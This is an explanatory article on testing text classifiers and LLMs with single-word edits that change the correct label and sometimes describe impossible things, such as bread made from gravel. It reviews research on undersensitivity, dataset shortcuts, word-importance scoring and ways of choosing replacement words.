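# Testing Text Classifiers with Word Changes That Alter the Label and Break Commonsense

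## What the test changes and what it measures

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, or labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. Two kinds of system do most of this sorting. One is a fine-tuned classifier, a pretrained language model, often a fairly small one such as BERT, trained further on labelled examples of one task. The other is a large language model (LLM) given a written instruction, or prompt, that lists the labels and includes a few examples or none. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared the two on four standard English datasets and found the fine-tuned models competitive and often more accurate, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Results differ by task, though. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025),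 most prompted LLMs matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment, but most did worse than one on topic and genre. Both kinds of system remain in use, so a test of classifiers has to work for both.

Researchers usually score a classifier on a benchmark, a shared collection of labelled texts with a training set to learn from and a separate test set for scoring. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine language tasks and kept the labels of some test sets private so that nobody could train on them. This stops memorisation, but the training and test texts usually come from the same source, and often from the same writers following the same instructions. If the writers had a habit that gives the label away, it will appear in both sets, and a high score does not show how the classifier arrived at its answers.

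In word-change testing, the tester takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces only one word, the label-determining word, so that the correct label changes. The classifier's answer should change too. In the harder version of the test, the new sentence also describes something that people know does not happen. There seems to be no standard benchmark for this version, so most of the evidence comes from related studies. A study counts as direct evidence if its edits both change the label and break commonsense, and as indirect evidence if they do only one of the two.

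### Three tasks

Sentiment classification labels the attitude in a text. GLUE's sentiment task, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative.

In natural language inference (NLI), each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, labelled by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. The researchers showed online workers a photo's caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a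 couch" as an example of a false one. A later corpus, MultiNLI, draws its premises from ten sources, including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports.

Fact verification means deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that people made by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The full FEVER task includes finding the evidence, but a word-change test supplies the evidence and needs only the last step, which is very close to NLI.

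The two datasets treat background knowledge differently. SNLI's writers were told to use the caption and "what you know about the world". FEVER's annotators were told to judge from the selected sentences without using their own world knowledge. FEVER's stricter rule is the one that suits edits that break commonsense.

### The bakery example and four kinds of edit

Take this item from an imaginary fact-verification set.

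Evidence: "The bakery makes its bread from wheat."
Claim: "The bread is made from wheat."

The original label is "supported." Replacing "wheat" with "rye" in the evidence, without changing the claim, makes the label "refuted." Replacing "wheat" with "gravel" also makes it "refuted," for the same reason, but bakeries use rye and not gravel.

It matters that the edit goes into the evidence, because general knowledge about bread then favours supported, while the correct label based on the text is refuted. If "gravel" were in the claim instead, the correct label would still be refuted, but a model could reach it from general knowledge without using the evidence.

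An edit can keep or change the correct label, and its result can be believable or absurd, which makes four combinations:

| Evidence after the edit | Result | Correct label | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery bakes its bread from wheat." | believable | supported | neutral edit |
| "The volcano makes its bread from wheat." | absurd | supported | neutral edit, absurd result |
| "The bakery makes its bread from rye." | believable | refuted | plausible control edit |
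| "The bakery makes its bread from gravel." | absurd | refuted | commonsense-violating edit |

The volcano sentence is easy to leave out, but the test is weaker without it. A classifier that outputs "refuted" whenever a text looks strange would get the gravel item right by accident but would get the volcano item wrong.

The same kinds of edits apply to the other tasks. "The waiter greeted us with a smile" is positive, and replacing "smile" with either "scowl" or "flamethrower" makes it negative. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis is "The dogs are running", replacing "running" in the premise with either "walking" or "floating" produces a contradiction.

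A strict annotator could object that a bakery using rye may use wheat as well. FEVER's guidelines tend to support this objection. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to answer "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when given a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. The annotator could also question whether both sentences concern the same bread. Bowman and colleagues note that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific conflicts with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same boat. The bakery labels assume one batch of bread and one main ingredient. Writing "only from wheat" in the original evidence would make the second assumption explicit.

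### Why most robustness tests miss undersensitivity

A classifier can respond wrongly to an edit in two ways. Oversensitivity means changing the answer when the correct label has not changed. Undersensitivity means keeping the answer when the correct label has changed. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define both errors formally, under the names "fickle" and "obstinate". Write f(x) for the classifier's label on a text x, O(x) for the correct label, and x′ for the edited text. Start from a text the classifier gets right, so f(x) = O(x). Then:

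- oversensitivity: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- undersensitivity: O(x′) ≠ O(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

An edit that preserves the label keeps O(x′) = O(x) by design, so it can never meet the condition for undersensitivity. For example, a program that prints "supported" for every input passes every label-preserving test because its answer never changes.

Most robustness research nonetheless uses label-preserving tests. Chen and colleagues (2022) said this of earlier work, and Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) made much the same point in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. More recently, *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) found that NLI models often change their answers after small rewordings that keep the meaning. Label-changing tests look for the opposite fault, in which a model keeps its answer even though the correct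 label has changed.

Chen and colleagues found undersensitivity in a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI by replacing one word per example with its antonym. In one pair, the premise reports that employers are still driving and the hypothesis that employers continue to operate vehicles. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the hypothesis, the model still output entailment, with 99.5% probability. The search found a swap that left the model's answer unchanged for about 57% of the examples it attacked. The true error rate is probably lower, because an antonym does not always change the correct label. Training the model to withstand synonym swaps raised the 57% figure. This evidence is indirect because the edits were not chosen to be absurd.

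Welbl and colleagues came closer to the gravel case, though in question answering. One of their passages says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, a BERT model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. The researchers then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". The passage doesn't answer the new question, but the model still gave "San Mateo", with 99% probability. This edit changes the correct response and is also absurd, but the absurdity was a by-product of the method, which drew replacement names from a large, automatically compiled list and kept those that raised the model's confidence in its old answer. The researchers checked 100 successful name swaps by hand and judged 84% of them valid.

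Both of those results concern BERT and are now dated. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 coding problems with pivotal words swapped, such as "max" for "min". Code that follows the edited problem should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54% of the programs did, and the reasoning versions of the models adapted no better than the ordinary ones. This measure can overstate adaptation because it counts any failure, and the models already failed roughly 8–15% of the unedited problems. However, the prompt still contained the original function name, and with a neutral name the share rose to about 66%. The evidence is indirect because the task is not classification and asking for a minimum does not break commonsense.

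### Shortcuts and the hypothesis-only result

A classifier may be undersensitive because the changed word never had much influence on its answer. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a benchmark but does not make the label correct. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of film reviews in which the name "Spielberg" appears mostly beside praise. A classifier can then learn to output "positive" for the name alone.

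They also planted shortcuts in training data to test whether models would rely on them. In one experiment, they inserted "honestly" into no one-star Yelp reviews, every five-star review, and a rising share of the reviews in between. A BERT model fine-tuned on these reviews scored 63.4% on a test set with the same pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. On an emotion dataset, the score fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. None of the models they tested, including Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, resisted every type of shortcut. These experiments show that models can learn planted shortcuts, but not how common such patterns are in real benchmarks. They are also only indirect evidence for word-change testing, because the planted word does not change the correct label.

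Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues gave the classic demonstration on real benchmarks in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). They trained fastText, a simple classifier that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences, on NLI hypotheses with the premises removed. Without a premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should do no better than always picking the most common label. On SNLI that baseline was 34.3%, and the classifier scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, where the baselines were about 35%, it scored 53.9% on the test set drawn from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one drawn from other genres.

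The clues came from how workers wrote the captions they were asked for. For a false caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true caption, they used general words such as "animal" or "outdoors", and both ideas appear in the example in the SNLI instructions. Neutral captions tended to be longer and to add a purpose or a cause.

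Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had been right. The strongest full NLI model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. So the model did get something from the premises, but its overall score of 86.5% owed a good deal to items that needed no premise. (The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, so the whole gap is not necessarily due to shortcuts.)

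These results are for models from 2018, but the problem in the data remains. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had LLMs write the hypotheses instead of human workers. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers reached 86–96% on the new data, against 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Fact verification has the same weakness. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues found in 2019 that a system given only FEVER's claims did as well as one that also had the evidence, partly because claims containing negation were so often labelled "refuted".

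One response is to collect harder data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark, ANLI, whose writers tried to fool the best models of the day, and hypothesis-only models did poorly on it. But in its later rounds a full model did hardly better, so a low hypothesis-only score there may only mean that the items are difficult. ANLI was still difficult in 2024, when Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found in *Lost in Inference* that the best LLMs they tested reached 80–90% on some NLI benchmarks but no more than 70% on ANLI.

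Small edits deal with the problem more directly. The original bakery item and the rye item have the same claim but different correct labels, so a classifier that uses only the claim must give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. Wang and colleagues built GLUE's diagnostic set partly on this principle, using closely matched sentence pairs with different labels. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, close to chance. Contrast sets, which are small groups of hand-edited test items, apply the same logic to existing benchmarks.

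Keeping the claim fixed still leaves some shortcuts. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, review findings that NLI models also rely on how many words the two sentences share. The gravel evidence still shares "bread" and "from" with the claim, so a classifier that relies on word overlap may well output "supported".

### Two suspicions

Suppose a classifier labels the gravel item "supported". It may have learned a shortcut from its benchmark, such as word overlap or a habit of the claim writers. Or it may use evidence well enough in ordinary cases but, because bread does come from wheat, have answered here from its world-knowledge prior, which is what it treats as true or likely before it reads the given text.

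The test needs the rye item because the gravel item alone does not distinguish these explanations. A shortcut based on the claim or on overlap works the same way whether the new word is "rye" or "gravel", so a classifier using one should fail on both. A classifier that overrides the evidence only when it is unbelievable should get rye right and gravel wrong. However, a very strong prior could override the rye sentence too, since wheat is the more usual grain, and one item may fail for an accidental reason, such as a rare word. The comparison becomes informative over many matched pairs.

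The label records only whether the evidence supports the claim, even when the evidence is implausible. Some people would say that a classifier is still right to distrust a report of gravel bread, since a human fact-checker would probably suspect a misprint. But a classifier that ignores surprising evidence in favor of what is usually true would also be unreliable on true reports of unusual events, where checking a claim against its source is most useful.

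## How to find the word that decides the label

The test requires the word that decides the label for a reader, which may not be the word that most influences the classifier. In "The waiter greeted us with a smile", a reader recognises the praise from "smile", but a classifier may rely mostly on "greeted" if that word appeared in many favourable training reviews. A tester who edited the most influential word would mostly choose edits that the classifier responds to, and so would miss undersensitivity, where the classifier keeps its prediction when the correct label changes.

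The word that most influences the classifier is still worth finding, because comparing it with the deciding word can reveal a problem. If the deciding word has little influence, that suggests undersensitivity. An influential word that doesn't affect a reader's choice of label may be a shortcut. Some research doesn't clearly separate shortcuts from deciding words. *DBR* (2025), a method for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts, counts the words that most influence the prediction as shortcuts. By that rule, "smile" would be a shortcut even in a classifier that works correctly.

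### Human marking

The simplest way to find the deciding word is to ask people. Following the definition, they can be asked to choose one word and name a replacement that would make a different label correct. Annotation projects more often ask for the parts of a text that support its label, which is a weaker condition. In "a warm, funny film", both adjectives support the positive label, but replacing either one alone gives a mixed review.

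How well people agree on which words decide the label depends on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for SST-2 film reviews, which averaged three marked words per sentence, and 0.46 for hate speech, which averaged nine. The SST-2 figure may overstate agreement, since the two annotators were checking words that an LLM had already marked.

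Fact verification looks harder. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had three people mark Wikipedia evidence for and against climate claims, and agreement averaged 0.36 on a similar scale. Some claims were vague, such as the claim that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or start date given. The bakery item avoids this problem because "wheat" fills the same place in the evidence and the claim, so a tester can find the deciding word by lining up the two sentences.

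### Deletion scores

A deletion score measures a word's influence on the classifier. The tester removes one word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of its original answer falls. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, write this as follows, where y is the classifier's answer on the full text x:

score(word) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without the word)

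A large positive score means the word supported the answer, a negative score means it counted against the answer, and a score near zero means removing it made little difference. The formula is still in use, for example in *AISA* (2026), a tool for highway-construction safety.

Suppose that a classifier gives the waiter sentence a 0.94 probability of being positive. All the numbers in this example are invented.

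| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" afterwards | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| greeted | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| smile | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| us | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| waiter | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The deciding word, "smile", has a quarter of the influence of "greeted". This is a reason to expect the classifier to answer "positive" when "scowl" replaces "smile", but it isn't proof. Deleting "smile" only tests the effect of removing the word, and it also leaves an ungrammatical sentence. To find out how the classifier responds to "scowl", we have to run it on the sentence with that word substituted.

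Deletion can also miss words that matter. Wallace and colleagues describe a review that expresses its praise in four ways, where removing any one of them changes little. A high score also doesn't make a word a good candidate for editing. In *Quantitative Stopword Generation for Sentiment Analysis via Recursive and Iterative Deletion* (2022), a deletion ranking for a small BERT-type model on SST-2 had "not", "but", "n't" and "never" at the top, with "is", "and" and "a" also in the first ten. "Not" often decides the label, but "a" probably almost never does.

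When a word's score looks wrong, it can be unclear whether the fault lies in the scoring method or in the model. Wallace and colleagues took 66 positive sentences and inserted "terribly" before a word of praise, as in "terribly impressive". Deletion scores ranked "terribly" as almost the most negative word in the sentence. The researchers blamed the scoring method, and a variant that compared each text with similar training examples did better. But the scores may have been accurate, since the model may have treated "terribly" as negative. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to know beforehand which words the model uses.

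### Gradient scores and the planted-shortcut test

Gradient-based scores use the model's internals to estimate how much each word influences the output. A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient measures how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One way to score a word is to take the gradient's overall size (the L2 norm), which is never negative and so does not show whether the word counted for or against the answer. Another, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the results, which approximates a deletion score without rerunning the model for each word. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one. LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes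 in the output.

These methods can contradict each other. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which the name "Eastwood" gets the highest score from one method and the lowest from two others, for the same BERT model. They therefore built a test with a known answer:

1. They invented marker words that appeared nowhere in the original data.
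2. They added training examples in which the markers alone set the label. In some datasets one marker was enough. In others the label depended on two markers appearing together, or on their order.
3. They trained a model on the mixed data and confirmed that it had learned the rule. It scored close to 100% on new texts containing the markers, while a model trained without them scored 50%.
4. They checked how often each scoring method ranked the markers at the top.

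The table gives the lowest and highest share of top-ranked words that were planted markers, across nine combinations of dataset and rule. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes a text word by word.

| Scoring method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, with a placeholder word as the blank | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
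| LIME, 3,000 trials | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method worked best for BERT but was unreliable for the LSTM. Scoring methods that worked for one-word rules often did worse on two-word rules, and most did worse on longer texts. A tester therefore has to validate a scoring method on the type of model being tested. Even a perfect result would identify only the words the model uses, which may not be the words that decide the label for a reader.

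More recent work uses less artificial shortcuts. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tied actors' names to good or bad film reviews in about 0.3% of the training data for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Putting the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) identified these names better than integrated gradients did. In larger prompted models, Brandl and Eberle found that the highest gradient-type scores often went to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text, rather than to the text's words.

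### Asking a language model

A prompted LLM can name a word as the reason for its answer, but that word may have had little influence. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two models built on Llama 2 for the single most important word in each text and then hid that word. The answer changed in only 12–25% of cases, depending on the model and task. On a sample of tweets, hiding the words the models named changed the answer 12–13% of the time, while hiding words chosen by deletion score changed it 30–34% of the time. Training the models on the words chosen by deletion score made the words they named more influential in most settings.

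In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B replace important words instead of hiding them. Each model named the words it considered most important, rewrote only those words to reverse the sentiment, and then classified the new text. With one word replaced, GPT-4o changed its answer on 69% of short product reviews and 62% of SST-2 sentences, and Llama did so on 82% and 70%. This evidence is indirect because the study did not require absurd replacements. The results are also hard to interpret because the same model chose the word, wrote the replacement and classified the new text. Where the answer stayed the same, the model may have been undersensitive, or the edit may not have changed the correct label.

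Some evidence supports models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted an LLM's behaviour better after seeing its explanations, and the best LLMs' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Brandl and Eberle found that the words LLMs pick overlap moderately with those people mark in English film reviews (0.4–0.6 for most models tested), but much less in climate claims (0.12–0.24). It seems reasonable to let an LLM propose words for sentiment and have a person confirm them, but people should probably mark the words themselves for fact verification.

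### Sorting words across a whole dataset

Marking texts one at a time is slow, so some researchers sort the vocabulary of a whole dataset. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, start from a classifier's most influential words and ask which of them are genuine. For each sentence containing a given word, they find the sentence without it whose context is most similar, and compare the two labels. With positive coded as 1 and negative as −1, the word's estimated effect over N sentences is:

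effect(word) = (1/N) × sum of (label of sentence − label of its match)

"It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2. A positive sentence about the direction of "Spielberg" matches a positive one about the direction of "Kevin", so that pair contributes 0. The average is unreliable for words with no close match, so the researchers trained a small classifier on both the effect and the quality of the matches, using a few hundred words that people had labelled genuine or spurious. Given one genuine word and one spurious word, it ranked them correctly 66–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

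Their second paper that year, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), uses a simpler rule to find what it calls causal words and then edits them:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier, which gives each word a positive or negative weight, and keep the words with large weights.
2. For each of these words, find the most similar context in a text that has the opposite label and contains another heavily weighted word.
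3. Count the word as causal if the similarity exceeds 0.95. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" reach 0.977.
4. Look up antonyms, and keep those whose weight has the opposite sign.
5. Replace every causal word in a training text with an antonym and reverse the label.
6. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

For example, replacing "boring" with "interesting" makes "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" a positive text. "Free" then appears under both labels, and its misleading negative weight shrinks from −1.41 to −0.92.

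The data were 1,707 IMDB film reviews for training and 488 for testing, the same reviews split into sentences, and 10,000 training sentences from Kindle book reviews. Each test set also had a version that people edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives accuracy on the original test texts, then on the edited ones.

| Training data | IMDB reviews | IMDB sentences | Kindle sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
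| Original texts only | 81.6% / 61.5% | 71.1% / 60.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
| Plus edits of automatically found words | 74.2% / 74.4% | 68.5% / 66.0% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
| Plus edits of words listed by people | 77.3% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| Plus texts edited by people | 81.8% / 86.9% | 70.5% / 76.2% | not available |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 12–25 points on the edited texts, but those gains came from word lists that people made. The fully automatic method gained 5.5–13 points. It found only 32 words for the film reviews, 27 of them correct, while the human lists had more than 280. The edits also lowered accuracy on the original texts, especially for Kindle. These results are indirect evidence about edits that break commonsense, because antonyms usually produce believable sentences. They also concern simple classifiers from 2020, though an LSTM showed much the same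 pattern.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, sort genuine words from shortcuts without training on human labels. They first list the important words using attention scores, which indicate how heavily BERT weights each word. They then compare these words across datasets, since "great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. The comparison wrongly flags words such as "delicious", which are genuine but specific to one subject. The last step therefore replaces each remaining word with similar words from synonym lists and a knowledge base, and keeps it as a suspected shortcut if accuracy drops a lot. In one negative kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" changed the classifier's prediction to "positive".

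Human annotators then judged the top 50 suspected shortcuts for each dataset. For the film reviews in SST-2, the share of true shortcuts rose from 2% after the first step to 32% after the last, so most of the flagged words were still not shortcuts. The share rose from 18% to 56% for Yelp restaurant reviews and from 78% to 100% for Amazon kitchen reviews. Hiding the confirmed shortcuts during training helped only slightly, raising a kitchen-review classifier's accuracy on SST-2 from 71.5% to 72.8%. The method's word replacements are neutral edits, so they test for oversensitivity and can only help a tester rule words out. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, later proposed a different warning sign, which is that shortcuts pull the embeddings of unrelated words together.

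### When no single word decides

A long review usually has no single word that determines its label. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the IMDB reviews averaged 213 words, and replacing three words changed GPT-4o's answer only 44% of the time. Many of the unchanged answers may have been correct, because the rest of the review stayed the same.

It is safest to leave such texts out of a one-word test. A tester who needs them can split them into sentences and look for a deciding word in each. Each sentence then needs its own label, though the label of the full text is usually correct. Wang and Culotta checked 500 sentences that had inherited their review's label and found that 484 were labeled correctly. They had kept only sentences containing a strongly weighted word, so the rate for arbitrary sentences is probably lower. The tester can also replace every deciding word at once, as Wang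 and Culotta's antonym method does, but should report those results separately, because a classifier can pass a test of several words by responding to only one of the changes.

For some tasks, the direction of the edit matters more than the length of the text. Bastings and colleagues point out that one toxic phrase makes a whole comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. One word can therefore make a long, polite comment toxic, but changing one word in a comment full of insults will rarely make it acceptable. Fact verification has a similar asymmetry, because the evidence must support every part of a claim to confirm it but need only contradict one part to refute it. When the evidence is long, it is easier to start from a supported claim and change one word to make it false.

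## How to replace the word

Once the tester knows which word determines the label, they can turn the seed text into a matched set of four texts: the original, a neutral edit, a plausible control edit and a commonsense-violating edit. The steps below also keep the classifier's behaviour from influencing the choice of words.

1. Choose a seed text with one deciding word and a label that few readers would dispute.
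2. Fix the new label before looking for words. For the bakery evidence, it is "refuted".
3. List believable words that would make the new label correct, such as "rye" and "barley".
4. List words that would make the same label correct but describe something that doesn't happen, such as "gravel" and "velvet".
5. Take one word from each list, choosing the two that are most alike in length, frequency and part of speech.
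6. Write the neutral edit by changing a word that doesn't decide the label.
7. Have people check the labels and the absurdity, and only then run the classifier.

If the tester runs the classifier earlier and drops the sets that look uninteresting, the final error rate partly reflects that selection. An absurd neutral edit, like the volcano sentence, is also worth adding as a fifth text.

The plausible and absurd edits must replace the same word, because the test measures the effect of absurdity by comparing them. Suppose the plausible edit changes "wheat" to "barley", but the absurd one changes "bread" to "thunder". A classifier might fail on the thunder sentence only because words in that position have little influence on its prediction. The two edits would also have different correct labels, since evidence about thunder neither supports nor refutes the claim about bread.

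The plausible and absurd edits must produce the same new label because classifiers often favour some labels over others. If the plausible edits in an NLI test changed the label to "neutral" and the absurd ones changed it to "contradiction", a classifier that outputs "contradiction" too readily would do better on the absurd edits, and absurdity would seem to make the task easier.

### Where to find replacements

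| Source | Usual result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | believable | many words have none, and the label may not change |
| Members of the same category | believable | categories overlap, so both words may be true at once |
| Names and numbers | believable if similar in type or size, otherwise absurd | the reader must know the usual type or size |
| Masked language models | mostly believable | favour likely words |
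| Human writers | either, depending on the instructions | slow, and writers have habits |
| Large language models | either, depending on the instructions | may change more than one word |

Antonyms work well for sentiment, where "boring" and "interesting" have opposite labels, but some words, such as "wheat", have no antonym. For fact verification and NLI, another word from the same category is usually a better replacement, provided that the two words exclude each other. "Poodle" is a poor replacement for "dog" because a poodle is a dog, so the label may stay the same.

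Numbers make it easy to control how absurd the result is. If a newborn weighs seven pounds in the evidence, changing "seven" to "eight" creates a believable contradiction, while changing it to "eighty" creates an impossible one, though the two replacements differ by only one letter. Swapping one person's name for another's is rarely absurd. With names, the absurdity comes from using the wrong type, as when Welbl and colleagues replaced a fort's name with a physicist's.

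People can write absurd sentences on request, and some datasets already contain them. *Does It Make Sense?* (2019) introduced pairs of similar statements in which only one makes sense, and *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) used the same format. In one pair, John puts either a turkey or an elephant into a fridge. People picked the sensible statement in the 2019 dataset 99.1% of the time. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reprints several pairs that differ by a single word, including one in which either a hospital or a restaurant provides access to medical care.

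These pairs are a good source of words, but a tester has to add a claim to check and a plausible control. The original task is to spot the nonsense, so the absurdity itself determines the answer. For the fridge pair, the evidence could be "The only thing John put into the fridge was a turkey", with the claim "John put a turkey into the fridge". Changing "turkey" to "chicken" in the evidence gives the plausible edit. For the absurd edit, "giraffe" works better than "elephant" because it has as many letters as "chicken" and doesn't turn "a" into "an".

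Some absurd sentences can also be read in a way that makes sense. *Does It Make Sense?* mentions that the elephant could be a toy, but argues that the turkey is still clearly more reasonable. That difference is enough when people compare the two sentences, but a classifier receives the elephant sentence alone. In another reprinted pair, "Wood" reads a text aloud, which is nonsense if the word means timber but normal if it is someone's name.

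### Exceptions to a general rule

Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, developed a procedure called WinoVenti for writing pairs in which one word decides whether a general rule or an exception applies. In one pair, Zeke says that an apple is either "delicious" or "rotten". A model then has to choose between "edible" and "inedible" to complete "The apple is". The procedure has five steps:

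1. Find properties that a model associates with a noun regardless of context. The researchers had BERT-large complete both "The apple is" and "The apple is not", and kept words that were among its top guesses for both.
2. Ask crowd workers for contrasting properties that could plausibly describe the noun. Workers also flagged statements that made no sense, which removed about 10% of the noun–property pairs.
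3. Keep a contrast only if BERT-large, without further context, rates the usual property as more likely than the exception.
4. Ask workers for two premises that differ by exactly one word, one leading to each property.
5. Have three people check that each premise allows only one of the answers and that the changed word isn't just a synonym of the answer. This removed "loaded test tube", for example, because "loaded" gives away "filled".

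The result was 2,176 pairs. BERT-large chose correctly in 89.8% of cases that followed the general rule but only 18.4% of the exceptions, while people scored about 90% on both. A model that ignored the premises would get nearly every rule-following case right and nearly every exception wrong, and average about 50%. BERT-large averaged 54%, so changing the deciding word had very little effect on its choices.

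These figures partly reflect step 3, which selected items on which BERT-large already favored the wrong answer. Eleven other models, all from 2021 or earlier, did somewhat better on the exceptions, at 19–32%, but were still far below people. The evidence is also indirect. The models filled in a blank instead of classifying a text, and the edits changed the correct answer without breaking commonsense, since step 2 was designed to keep out nonsense and allow only real exceptions such as rotten apples.

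A tester could adapt the procedure by asking workers in step 2 for properties that could not describe the noun. Step 3 is also useful because an absurd edit is a harder test when the model's world-knowledge prior is strong, but this step ties the test set to one model. Even for the strongest associations, the other models' overlap with BERT-large was only 0.42–0.65, where 1 means identical. Facts that nearly everyone knows, such as that bread comes from grain, are probably fairer for comparing several classifiers.

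### Filters that remove absurd sentences

A masked language model, such as BERT, guesses a hidden word from the words around it, so it can suggest thousands of replacements cheaply. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, used several of these models to make neutral edits of SNLI and MultiNLI items. They took a word that the premise and the hypothesis share and replaced it in both, so that the relation between the sentences stayed the same. Each model suggested 200 words, and the researchers kept a word only if it met four conditions:

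- It was at least as probable in that position as the original word.
- It was the same part of speech.
- It didn't already appear in the item. If "poodle" replaced "boy" in "two poodles and a boy swim", for example, the hypothesis "only one boy swims" would no longer follow.
- The models suggested it for both the premise and the hypothesis.

The probability condition removed the most words. Among replacements for nouns in SNLI, 75–94% were the right part of speech, depending on the model that suggested them, but only 8–20% were probable enough. In a final check of 100 filtered edits from each of three test sets, 91–100% were fluent and kept the original label.

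Zgreabăn and colleagues then tested fine-tuned NLI models and two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models were about as accurate on the edited items, scored individually, as on the originals. The researchers also used a stricter score, which counts an original as correct only if the model gets at least a set share of its edited versions right. Most models scored below their normal accuracy once the required share exceeded about half. This is indirect evidence about oversensitivity, because the edits keep the label and are meant to be believable.

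The same probability filter would remove the sentences that a commonsense-violating test needs. After "The bakery makes its bread from", a masked language model will almost certainly rate "gravel" as less likely than "wheat", so the filter would remove it. The filter would probably remove "barley" too, since wheat is more usual, so it is also unsuitable for the plausible control.

To make the absurd edit, a tester can keep the part-of-speech condition but choose from the least probable words. People still have to check the results, because improbable words aren't always absurd. For example, spelt is an uncommon ingredient, but bakers do make bread from it.

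Zgreabăn and colleagues also tried leaving out the probability condition, and the models' scores fell. This suggests that unlikely words make an item harder even when the label stays the same, which is another reason to include an absurd neutral edit. Some of the drop may come from faulty edits that the filter would have caught. The researchers' annotation guide includes an absurd edit in which "hole" replaces "worker", so that a hole is on a cherry picker in a palm tree. It gets 5 out of 5 for keeping the label but 1 out of 5 for fluency. Their rules would reject it because they required a total of at least 9.

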